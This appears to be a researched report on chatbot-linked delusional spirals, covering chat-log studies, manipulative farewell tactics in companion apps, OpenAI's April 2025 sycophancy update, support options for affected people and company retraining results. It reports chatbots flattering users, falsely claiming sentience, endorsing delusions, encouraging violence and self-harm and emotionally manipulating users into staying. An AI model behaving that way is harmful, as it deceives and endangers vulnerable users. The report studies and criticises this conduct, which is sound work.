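### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many came from the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in news stories. One died by suicide. The 4,761 conversations had a median length of 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the files recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Two people supplied 48 percent of the messages, so totals for the whole dataset largely reflect those two.

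The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 things to look for, which they call codes, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient" and "the user expresses social isolation." There were too many messages (391,562) to check by hand against every code, so they used a language model as a judge. For each code, it scored how well a message matched the description from 0 to 10, quoted the words that supported the score and explained its reasoning. A message counted as a match if it scored above a cutoff, usually 7 or 9.

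To check the judge, people labeled 560 messages without seeing its answers, three people to a message. It missed very little of what they found, but it also flagged a lot that they didn't. Of the 299 messages it flagged, most of the human raters agreed on only 183. Its reliability varied enormously between codes:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over the 19 users | Flags that people confirmed |
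|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the idea grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

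The best known result is that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages. That number is fairly reliable despite the judge's mistakes, because praise and reassurance alone account for 65 percent and people mostly confirmed those flags. But the code is much broader than sycophancy in the usual sense, since it includes statements like "You're on the right track" even when that is true.

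The study also has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues chose these 19 people because they had been harmed, and did not code the chats of people who came to no harm. ChatGPT might praise everyone in 65 percent of its messages, in which case the figure would not show what went wrong for these users. The claims of sentience are more informative because they are false, or at least unsupported, whoever the user is. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and all 19 users wrote to it as though it were.

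Romantic talk was common too. Fifteen users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. Moore and colleagues report that after a user did so, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest within the next three messages. That figure is a ratio of odds, and their message counts imply that the probability rose from about 52 percent to about 89 percent. Part of that rise reflects differences between users, because the 52 percent average includes chats with people who never expressed romantic interest.

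The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read every message the judge had flagged and removed 12 false alarms. Within three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2 percent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent.

Moore and colleagues examined a chatbot's replies to 82 messages about violence. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 percent. One sentence of their paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, but their chart and later summary both give 33.3, so the 17 is probably the figure for discouragement, put there by mistake. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that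 he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him.

Even the 33.3 percent figure is uncertain. People checked the users' violent messages by hand, but only the judge labeled the replies, and in the test people confirmed just 3 of the 10 messages it had flagged for facilitating violence. The judge may be more accurate on replies to violent messages, where real cases are more common. But only two of the 19 users sent more than four such messages, so the percentage may describe very few people. Whatever the true percentage, it's alarming that this happened at all, as it did in the example above.

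### How long a delusional message keeps its influence

The codes show what was in the conversations but not who was leading whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using nearly the same set of messages. A model judged each message and marked 15.3 percent of users' messages and 28.6 percent of chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then tested how well earlier delusional messages predict the next one.

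They allow for four kinds of influence: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each of them on their own later messages. For a chatbot message, the equation is

$$\text{log-odds of a delusional message} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}}$$

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that influences can simply add up. The baseline α is the level when nobody has written anything delusional. Each *z* is a running total of earlier delusional messages, one total for the user's and one for the chatbot's own, and each β says how strongly that total matters. A matching equation covers the user's messages. The totals fade with every turn:

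$$z_{\text{now}} = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{\text{before}} + \text{new delusional messages})$$

A large λ means influence fades quickly. Dividing 0.69 by λ gives the half-life, the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence. If new delusional messages arrive faster than the old ones fade, their total influence grows.

| Influence | Effect of one delusional message on the odds of the next | Half-life, in turns | Messages where the total raised the odds more than 7.4 times |
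|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 times | 0.46 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 times | 0.81 | 0.8% |
| User on own messages | 2.1 times | 2.40 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on own messages | 2.6 times | 2.52 | 25.8% |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect three replies later. The chatbot's own delusional messages influence its later replies for much longer. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the person who pushed it has stopped. Using the average estimates, a chatbot starts with about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion. The chance is 21 percent if the user has just endorsed one, and 60 percent if the chatbot's own last five messages were all delusional, even when the user has written nothing delusional in the meantime.

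If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot could keep a delusional spiral going by staying consistent with what it wrote earlier, even if it stopped the flattery that people usually blame. The New York Times test on Allan Brooks's transcript supports this, since Gemini and Claude went along with a story they had not started.

The evidence about the chatbot's effect on the *user* is weaker. Mehta and colleagues' two-way model fitted far better than one in which chatbots echo users without influencing them (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, where anything above about 8 would have been significant). But with 390,000 messages, even a small effect passes that test easily. The test also shows only that chatbots' messages help predict what users write next, which economists call Granger causality and which can occur without causation.

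Labeling errors could make a delusion seem to start with the chatbot when it started with the user. The judge missed about one in five delusional messages from users. If it misses one but catches the delusion in the chatbot's reply, and the user's next message is also delusional, the chatbot appears to have voiced the delusion first. The judge also read the three preceding messages before labeling each one, so a delusional reply could have influenced how it labeled the user's answer. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error.

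Settling this would require an experiment that tries to make people delusional, which would be unethical. The model resets at the start of each conversation, so it can't be used to study memory across chats, and it leaves out times when a chatbot corrected the user. A safer experiment is to give chatbots a real conversation from the middle of a delusional spiral and see whether they recover. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has begun to measure chatbots' behavior with tests based on real conversations.

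### Keeping people in the conversation

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they went on for more than 50 percent longer. Chatbots may use romance to hold people's attention, but these findings don't establish that.

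The numbers would look the same if long conversations produced romance. People rarely declare their love in the first few messages, whereas someone who is still writing after a thousand has had time to become attached and may write a thousand more. Comparing messages at the same *relative* point doesn't help, because halfway through a 5,000-message conversation there are 2,500 messages left, and halfway through a 14-message one there are seven. A user's loneliness and infatuation could also cause both the romantic messages and the longer conversations. Moore and colleagues accept that the link could run in either direction.

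Randomized trials are a better guide. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots became less engaging over time, which doesn't fit the simple explanation.

There is more direct evidence about one moment in a conversation, the goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In one version of the paper they classify 43 percent of the responses as emotionally manipulative, and in another about 37 percent. They sort them into six tactics, for which msg global, a co-author's firm, gives sample lines:

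- suggesting that it is too soon to go ("Leaving already?")
- hinting at something the user will miss ("I took a selfie today, want to see it?")
- claiming to need the user ("I exist only for you…")
- pressing for an explanation ("Why are you leaving?")
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- role-playing physical restraint ("I grabbed your wrist to stop you from leaving")

The researchers then tried these tactics on about 3,300 people in controlled chats. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lines that aroused curiosity, such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing…", kept people longer than lines that aroused guilt. Many people who recognized the tactic stayed anyway, because it felt rude not to answer.

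These experiments show cause and effect, which the chat logs can't, but only over a short time. Staying for a few more messages is not emotional dependence, and the volunteers had no long relationship with the chatbot. A lonely person who hears "I exist only for you" every night for a year might react quite differently, and no one has tested that. Most users would also never see such a message, because they presumably just close the app. Only 11 to 23 percent say goodbye explicitly, according to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025).

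It isn't clear whether companies wanted their chatbots to manipulate users. A model trained on romantic fiction could act like a clinging lover without anyone intending it. But companies can evidently avoid this. The wellness app Flourish showed no manipulation, while the rate was almost 60 percent for the apps PolyBuzz and Talkie.

### Why people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

The logs have no comparison group, but experiments on sycophancy do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions, on average, 49 percent more often than other people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted against the poster, yet the models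 sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people measured how a chatbot's approval affects its users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, perhaps because it is easier to change your mind about a conflict you didn't experience.

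Cheng and colleagues tested two obvious remedies for chatbot flattery. In one experiment, they replaced a warm, human-sounding style with a flat, mechanical one, and people were swayed just as much. In another, they told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it affected their judgment equally. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore not protect them from its flattery.

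The study's main weakness is that it had no neutral chatbot. One version approved of the user's actions and the other disapproved, so some of the difference in results may come from the critical version making people feel worse about themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The "dependence" in the title refers to people saying they would be about 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions, not to distress or lost friendships.

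That 13 percent still matters a great deal commercially. People rated the sycophantic replies as higher quality and trusted the chatbot more. Some called it "objective" when it had only repeated their own view. A company that asks users which model they like will tend to pick the one that flatters users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This is roughly what happened at OpenAI. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores replies in training on several signals at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users.

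For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

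The update reached all users by April 25. OpenAI admits that besides flattering people, the new version validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

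Before release, the update did fine on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update because the other results were good. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the measurements look good.

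The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest why the user trial didn't help. People like sycophantic replies, so a trial that measures whether they like the model will count sycophancy as a success.

Withdrawing the update did not remove the underlying problem. The flawed version was available for less than a week, while the logs that Moore and colleagues collected cover months or years. The shortest of the 11 logs with usable dates spans 346 days. Allan Brooks's spiral began a week after OpenAI restored the older model.

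## Where can an affected person or family get help?

Someone in trouble after long conversations with a chatbot can go to the same doctors, crisis lines and emergency services as anyone else in distress. They can also join a support group for people who have been through a delusional spiral or watched a relative go through one. Nobody appears to have tested a treatment made for this kind of harm, so most advice comes from experience with psychosis and addiction.

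### When it is an emergency

A person needs emergency care if they may be about to kill themselves or hurt someone else, or if they can no longer look after themselves. Someone who has gone days without sleep or food also needs urgent help, even if they feel wonderful. When police reached the home of Étienne Brisson's relative in Quebec City, he seemed not to have eaten or slept in days, and they took him to a psychiatric hospital, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (2025). Sudden confusion may have a physical cause that a hospital can check for, such as an infection or a drug.

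In the United States and Canada, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK, Samaritans answer the phone day and night on 116 123, and NHS 111 can direct callers to local crisis services. These lines also take calls from worried relatives. Whoever answers will listen, help the caller get through the next few hours safely and suggest where to go next.

No crisis line appears to have a service specifically for chatbot harm. A suicidal person doesn't need one, because the immediate danger is the same whatever led to it, but a relative might, because the person answering may never have heard of a delusional spiral. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes a mother who had help from both crisis lines and a support group. Her son was using methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT. While he screamed in the basement, she sat at the top of the stairs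 and texted suicide hotlines. On one of those nights she also heard from Dex, the support-group moderator, whose own marriage had ended after his wife's spiral.

### What clinicians advise

The American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, Psychiatric News, published a special report on the subject in October 2025. It puts safety first, then a clinical assessment and a pause in any harmful chatbot use. Clinicians can't assess the problem without knowing that the patient uses a chatbot, and many never ask.

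More than three-quarters of the psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who brought up using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Among psychologists whose patients used chatbots for company or as a mental health aid, 36 percent reported a patient becoming dependent and 15 percent reported distorted thinking or delusions, while 68 percent said such patients felt supported. Only 6.3 percent of the psychologists invited took part, and those who had seen such patients may have been more likely to respond. The association's guide for patients recommends checking a chatbot's advice and limiting use so it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact.

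Shaddy Saba of New York University compares asking about AI to asking about drugs or alcohol, in InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. In both cases a patient who expects a lecture is likely to hide the answer. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer clinicians a set of open questions under five headings:

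| Heading | What the clinician asks about | What might cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which chatbots, how often, what private information | Intensive use, or no other source of support |
| Why | Which needs the chatbot meets that nothing else does | Constant reassurance, or replacing people |
| Attachment | How it feels to be unable to use it | Strong emotional reliance |
| Reality and risk | Whether it has changed beliefs or treatment decisions, and any talk of suicide | Reinforced delusions, unsafe advice, refusing treatment |
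| Effect on functioning | Sleep, work, relationships and recovery | Withdrawal from people or from treatment |

If a patient has talked to a chatbot about suicide, the clinician should carry out an ordinary suicide risk assessment, which these questions cannot replace. Hudon and colleagues drew up the questions from published research and have not validated them with patients, so clinicians can ask them but should not use them as a test. Hudon and colleagues also recommend recording how long the patient uses ChatGPT, what for and with what effect, because writing only "uses ChatGPT" in the notes is of little use. These details would also help researchers who study patient records.

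The next step is to look at the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't reveal what they told it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest reading excerpts with the patient to see how the chatbot reinforced a belief.

The case of a 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother shows why a summary of a chat isn't enough. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life." If she had described the conversation from memory, she might have mentioned only one of these statements. Her doctors also found causes outside the chat, including lack of sleep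 and a prescribed stimulant.

Few clinicians have time to read thousands of pages of chat transcripts. The most useful excerpts are probably from the days when the belief took hold and the days just before the person stopped sleeping or taking medication.

#### Cutting down or stopping

Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis told the National Academy of Medicine that the most important treatment is to limit time with the chatbot or remove it altogether. He thinks this "should be adequate" if it happens before a delusion becomes fixed, although a clinician would also consider other treatments. For compulsive use, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* proposes reducing use gradually instead, as with other behavioral addictions.

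These recommendations may suit different people. If the chatbot is strengthening a delusion, there is a strong case for stopping at once, because continued use could make the belief firmer. If the chatbot is a lonely person's main source of company, stopping suddenly could leave them with nobody. No trial has compared the two approaches. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI did not measurably worsen people's emotional state, but all the participants had volunteered to stop.

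Patients may still be able to use the chatbot in hospital. Brisson's relative kept writing to his chatbot, which he knew as AlisS, from a psychiatric ward. It called his treatment unfair and offered to help him use the 21 days to write a book chapter about AI sentience. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends discussing with some patients a "digital safety care plan" that would restrict their access to chatbots while they are acutely ill.

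Morrin and colleagues use a similar name for a different plan, in which the patient keeps the chatbot and gives it instructions. Their proposal appeared in the preprint of *Delusions by design?*, and the research led to a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. Rachel Sim, who covered that paper for the news site Digit, reports that it calls for users and clinicians to design safeguards together. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes what a plan might contain:

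- themes that have appeared in the patient's earlier delusions
- early signs that the patient is becoming ill again
- permission for the chatbot to step in gently when it detects them
- a message that the patient wrote while well, for the chatbot to show at such a time

The idea is appealing because the patient makes the decisions while well enough to make them. But someone becoming manic could delete the instructions in a minute or open a different chatbot. In a very long conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages could also weaken the instructions' effect. Until someone tests the plan, a patient with a history of psychosis would be unwise to rely on it alone.

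#### Treating the illness as well

Olisaeloka and colleagues also recommend restoring sleep, reducing drug use and strengthening the patient's contact with other people. These steps don't replace treatment for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Girgis says that people with established psychosis who do very well almost always keep taking medication, so anyone whose chatbot has advised them to stop should talk to their prescriber before doing so.

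Families can tell a doctor what the patient leaves out. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His parents reported that he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A doctor who didn't know this might have increased the dose.

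### What relatives can say

When David asked his friend Michael about some computer code that didn't work, Michael sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations and said he had found a critical flaw in physics. David felt he was talking to a member of a cult. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* tells their story. There is no handbook for this situation, it notes, but the mental health experts it consulted recommend compassion.

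The Human Line Project uses a method called LEAP, which the psychologist Xavier Amador developed for talking to people with psychosis who don't believe they are ill. De Boer, in *AI Psychosis*, reports that experts recommend it to relatives because it avoids making the person defensive. The letters stand for listen, empathize, agree and partner. In practice, this could mean:

- **Listen.** Ask what the chatbot has been telling them, and hear the answer out without correcting it.
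- **Empathize.** Respond to the feeling. Someone who thinks they must save the world is probably frightened and tired.
- **Agree.** Find something true that you both accept, such as that they have hardly slept this week.
- **Partner.** Suggest a step that you both want, such as a night's rest, a visit to the doctor or an expert's opinion on the theory.

Relatives following the third step should still not agree with the delusion, since the chatbot is already doing that. If the person asks directly whether they believe it, relatives can kindly say no and return to what is worrying the person.

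Directly attacking the belief can fail because the person would have to admit at once that they were wrong and that a machine fooled them. Brisson compares the task to persuading someone that they are in an abusive relationship. The chatbot may also have warned them that nobody would understand, so a relative's anger seems to confirm the warning. Micky Small, the Los Angeles writer who waited on a beach for a soulmate, now offers relatives a free five-day email course, *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*. She promises to explain why shaming the person or telling them to "just stop" backfires, and to provide scripts for the hardest conversation.

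Some people have changed their minds after learning of a stranger's similar experience. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, talked with ChatGPT from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m., and it told him that he was uniquely qualified to protect others. Then he saw Allan Brooks on CNN, describing very similar messages. James, a man from upstate New York who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recognized himself in a newspaper article about Brooks, according to Michigan Public. A relative can argue for hours about whether the user is the chosen one, but that belief is harder to hold once the user learns that the chatbot told someone else the same thing.

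So it may help to leave such a story where the person can find it, perhaps once they have begun to express doubts. This won't work for everyone. Brooks told Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone who insists that Brooks was right and never delusional. No one seems to have tested LEAP, or any other way of talking to people with chatbot-related delusions.

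### The Human Line Project

Brisson was running small businesses in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, when his relative fell ill. He looked for help, found very little, and sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Six of the first ten people who replied described a hospital stay or a death. He started the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while his relative was still in the hospital.

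A support group grew out of these contacts. Futurism reported that it had just over two dozen active members in July 2025, and it had nearly 200 by late that year. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400 in mid-2026. Members include former users, relatives and a few clinicians and researchers.

When the group was easy to join, defenders of AI came to mock the members, and people still deep in a delusion posted long messages written by their chatbots or argued that their discovery was real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in. New members then write an introduction and can read everyone else's, which shows them how alike the stories are.

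The group meets on Discord, an online chat platform, where members are available day and night so that someone who feels the urge to open ChatGPT at three in the morning has somewhere else to go. The group also holds four video meetings a week, which about 20 people attend. Much of the conversation has nothing to do with AI. Members share pictures of pets and meals, make art together and remind one another to go outside.

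Relatives have their own channel and calls. People who have just left a spiral often want to go over its ideas in detail, and some still speak of their chatbot with reverence. That can be unbearable for someone whose wife has left or whose son is missing. But most channels and one weekly call are open to everyone, and Dex has found it useful, though painful, to learn how important and understood the chatbot made people feel. James says hearing from relatives shows former users where a spiral can lead.

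The group's moderators, including Brooks, Small and James, have been through spirals themselves. Brooks became its first employee in the fall of 2025. When a member goes back to the chatbot, the moderators contact them to say they can return to the group, and Brooks says they often do within a week or ten days. He and Brisson have had the most success with people who already doubt their beliefs. Scientific delusions are easier to challenge than spiritual ones because someone can check the mathematics.

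The group may not last. Brisson and a colleague had put $65,000 of their savings into it by November 2025, and Brisson told The Hustle he could keep it going for perhaps another year and a half.

### Other groups

Paul Hebert, who has worked in technology for 30 years, announced the AI Recovery Collective in December 2025 after what he describes as a severe crisis involving a chatbot. He planned an online community that people could reach through an ordinary web page, so that families in crisis wouldn't have to learn a new app. AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025) also describes plans for family guides and a directory of therapists. The community was due to open in early 2026, so families should check which services are running. The document is a press release that also advertises Hebert's book, and it calls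 the book's recovery method "evidence-based" without citing any study of whether the method works.

People whose main problem is compulsive use may feel out of place in a group that mostly discusses delusions. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a twelve-step fellowship, holds online meetings for people who can't control their use of technology. Reddit also has forums for people trying to give up companion chatbots, though some are moderated more closely than others. Less help is available for someone grieving for an AI partner after a company changed the model. A recovery group may treat the relationship as the problem, and a forum for people with AI partners may encourage the person to start a new one.

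### Does peer support work?

No one appears to have evaluated the Human Line Project or any similar group. The project's moderators say they have helped several people avoid a breakdown, and the members who speak to reporters are grateful. But people it didn't help have probably left. If the group works best with people who already doubt their delusion, some of them might have recovered without it.

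The closest comparison to the Human Line may be groups for people who hear voices. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) describes a British study which found that such groups online reduced isolation, helped members get along better with their voices and made them more hopeful about the future. It is reasonable to expect the Human Line to relieve loneliness and shame similarly, since its members describe this. But hearing-voices groups generally let people keep their own explanation of the voices, whereas the Human Line tries to free people from a false belief. The British study therefore can't show whether a support group weakens delusions, prevents relapse or keeps anyone out of the hospital.

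The Human Line's moderators already speak to every applicant, so they could ask each one how firmly they hold the belief, how much they sleep and how many hours they spend with a chatbot, then ask again three months later. Comparing members with people still waiting to join would show whether members had improved more than they would have without the group.

#### Support without training

The Human Line tells members that it does not replace therapy. A volunteer may still be the first to hear that someone is suicidal, or may mistake the start of bipolar disorder for a spiral that friendly conversation can resolve. Moderators face risks too. Brooks had suicidal thoughts when his own spiral ended in May 2025, and within months he was helping other people through theirs. A group like this needs a clinician whom moderators can call and a written rule for when to contact emergency services. It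 also needs to let moderators take time off.

Peer support may come from an untrained volunteer, but at three in the morning the realistic alternative for many people is the chatbot. Peer support seems worth trying alongside medical care, as long as it doesn't delay that care.

#### Groups that work with lawyers

The Human Line also refers people to lawyers, reporters and researchers. It connected Brooks with the lawyers who filed his suit against OpenAI. He now runs the support community while the case continues. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his relative's illness was "this is the next mass tort," meaning lawsuits by many people over the same product.

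These referrals can help someone who has lost their savings and may have a legal claim but doesn't know how to pursue it. A lawyer can tell them about deadlines. But a lawsuit can conflict with recovery, because a plaintiff must blame the chatbot to win compensation, but may need to think about their drinking, their sleep or an earlier illness to stay well. The company's lawyers may also demand to see what a plaintiff wrote to other members, and the law doesn't usually protect those messages as it protects conversations with a therapist.

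No reporting on the Human Line suggests that it has pressured anyone to sue. Still, new members should ask who will see their story, and the group should make clear that they can get help without sharing it. Someone who has just come out of a delusion can ask a lawyer about filing deadlines without deciding right away whether to sue.

### Saving the chats and reporting what happened

The conversations may matter later to a doctor, a researcher or a court. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their history, which is important to do before deleting any chats or closing the account. A download is better than copied text if it preserves the dates. Other useful records include stored memories and custom instructions, screenshots of the most serious messages, and notes on which model the person used and when they stopped sleeping or changed medication.

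Rereading thousands of affectionate messages could draw someone back to the chatbot, so a trusted friend might keep the saved chats. Relatives should ask permission before copying another person's chats. Copying them secretly may be illegal and could destroy the trust that relatives need to help.

Telling the chatbot about the harm does not notify the company, as Brooks discovered. Users have to contact the company's support team themselves and should keep a copy of what they send. They may not get an answer; Hebert says he received no reply. Morrin says in Pharmaceutical Technology that companies should provide accessible tools for reporting concerns and respond promptly.

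Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, or to their state's attorney general. The commission uses complaints to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't resolve individual ones. In March 2025 a mother told the commission that ChatGPT had advised her son, during a "delusional breakdown," to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of only seven complaints that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions and paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. By that November the Human Line had documented more than 240 cases of harm of various kinds, so most of the people affected probably never thought of telling a regulator.

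## Can chatbots be trained to respond more safely?

Chatbots can be trained to respond more safely on tests. When researchers replayed real conversations from delusional spirals, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7 percent of its replies, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2 percent. But 2026 models from two other companies did so in more than 60 percent, and GPT-5.4 gets worse as a conversation grows longer. Nobody has shown that better replies have reduced harm to users.

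### How companies retrain a model

A company has to decide what a good answer to a delusional user is before it can train a model to give one. OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe signs of trouble, such as mania, along with good and bad ways to respond. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped over the previous few months, some by writing ideal replies to difficult messages and others by rating replies from different models.

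A company can use replies and ratings like these to change a model in two ways. It can train the model to predict a clinician's reply word by word, just as the model first learned to predict books and articles. Or it can use reinforcement learning, the same training on ratings that made models flatter users, but score the replies by clinicians' standards.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version is more explicit that the models should avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respect users' relationships with other people, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

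In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot takes the fear seriously, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It suggests slow breathing and talking to a friend or doctor. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) uses the clinical term "non-collusive empathy" for acknowledging how an experience feels without agreeing with the false belief. But the chatbot ends by inviting the user to keep talking, which may be the wrong advice for someone who has been chatting all night.

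Anthropic described a similar process in December 2025. It combines people's ratings of Claude's replies with examples based on the company's idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic later added training data on relationship advice, where users often want to hear that their partner is at fault. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in these conversations, and less often on other topics too.

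Both companies have published less about chatbots' claims to have feelings or be sentient, and their 2025 results include no separate score for these claims. OpenAI's rules on relationships are clearer. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report released with a new model in September 2026, models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. With users who seem to be under 18, models should also refuse romantic role-play and not present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

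A model that gives a good first answer can still become less safe over hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can read in later conversations. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence, so a user who believes he has broken the world's encryption would probably not trigger one.

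Another idea is to bring the model back to reality at regular intervals. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared this with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Their pilot had only nine simulated conversations for each approach, too few to establish which works best.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

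To evaluate its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI estimated how often replies in real ChatGPT traffic broke its guidelines, asked clinicians to grade more than 1,800 replies, and used a language model to grade replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject.

| Subject | Bad replies in real traffic | Bad replies, graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good replies in the automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
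|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50%, then 97% |

The automated test has the most impressive numbers but is the weakest evidence. OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to define a good reply, so a score of 92 percent shows that the model has learned the guides, not that the guides are right. The clinicians are a better check, and they saw a smaller improvement, although they were comparing the update with a different model. They also agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if two people answered at random.

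These improvements may not last from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, but better than the August version.

Anthropic's results show how much depends on the test. The table gives the share of appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
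| A single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation that an older Claude model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look equally safe when tested on single messages, but Opus 4.1 often failed in the longer tests. Those tests are more realistic, because people in a delusional spiral rarely send just one message.

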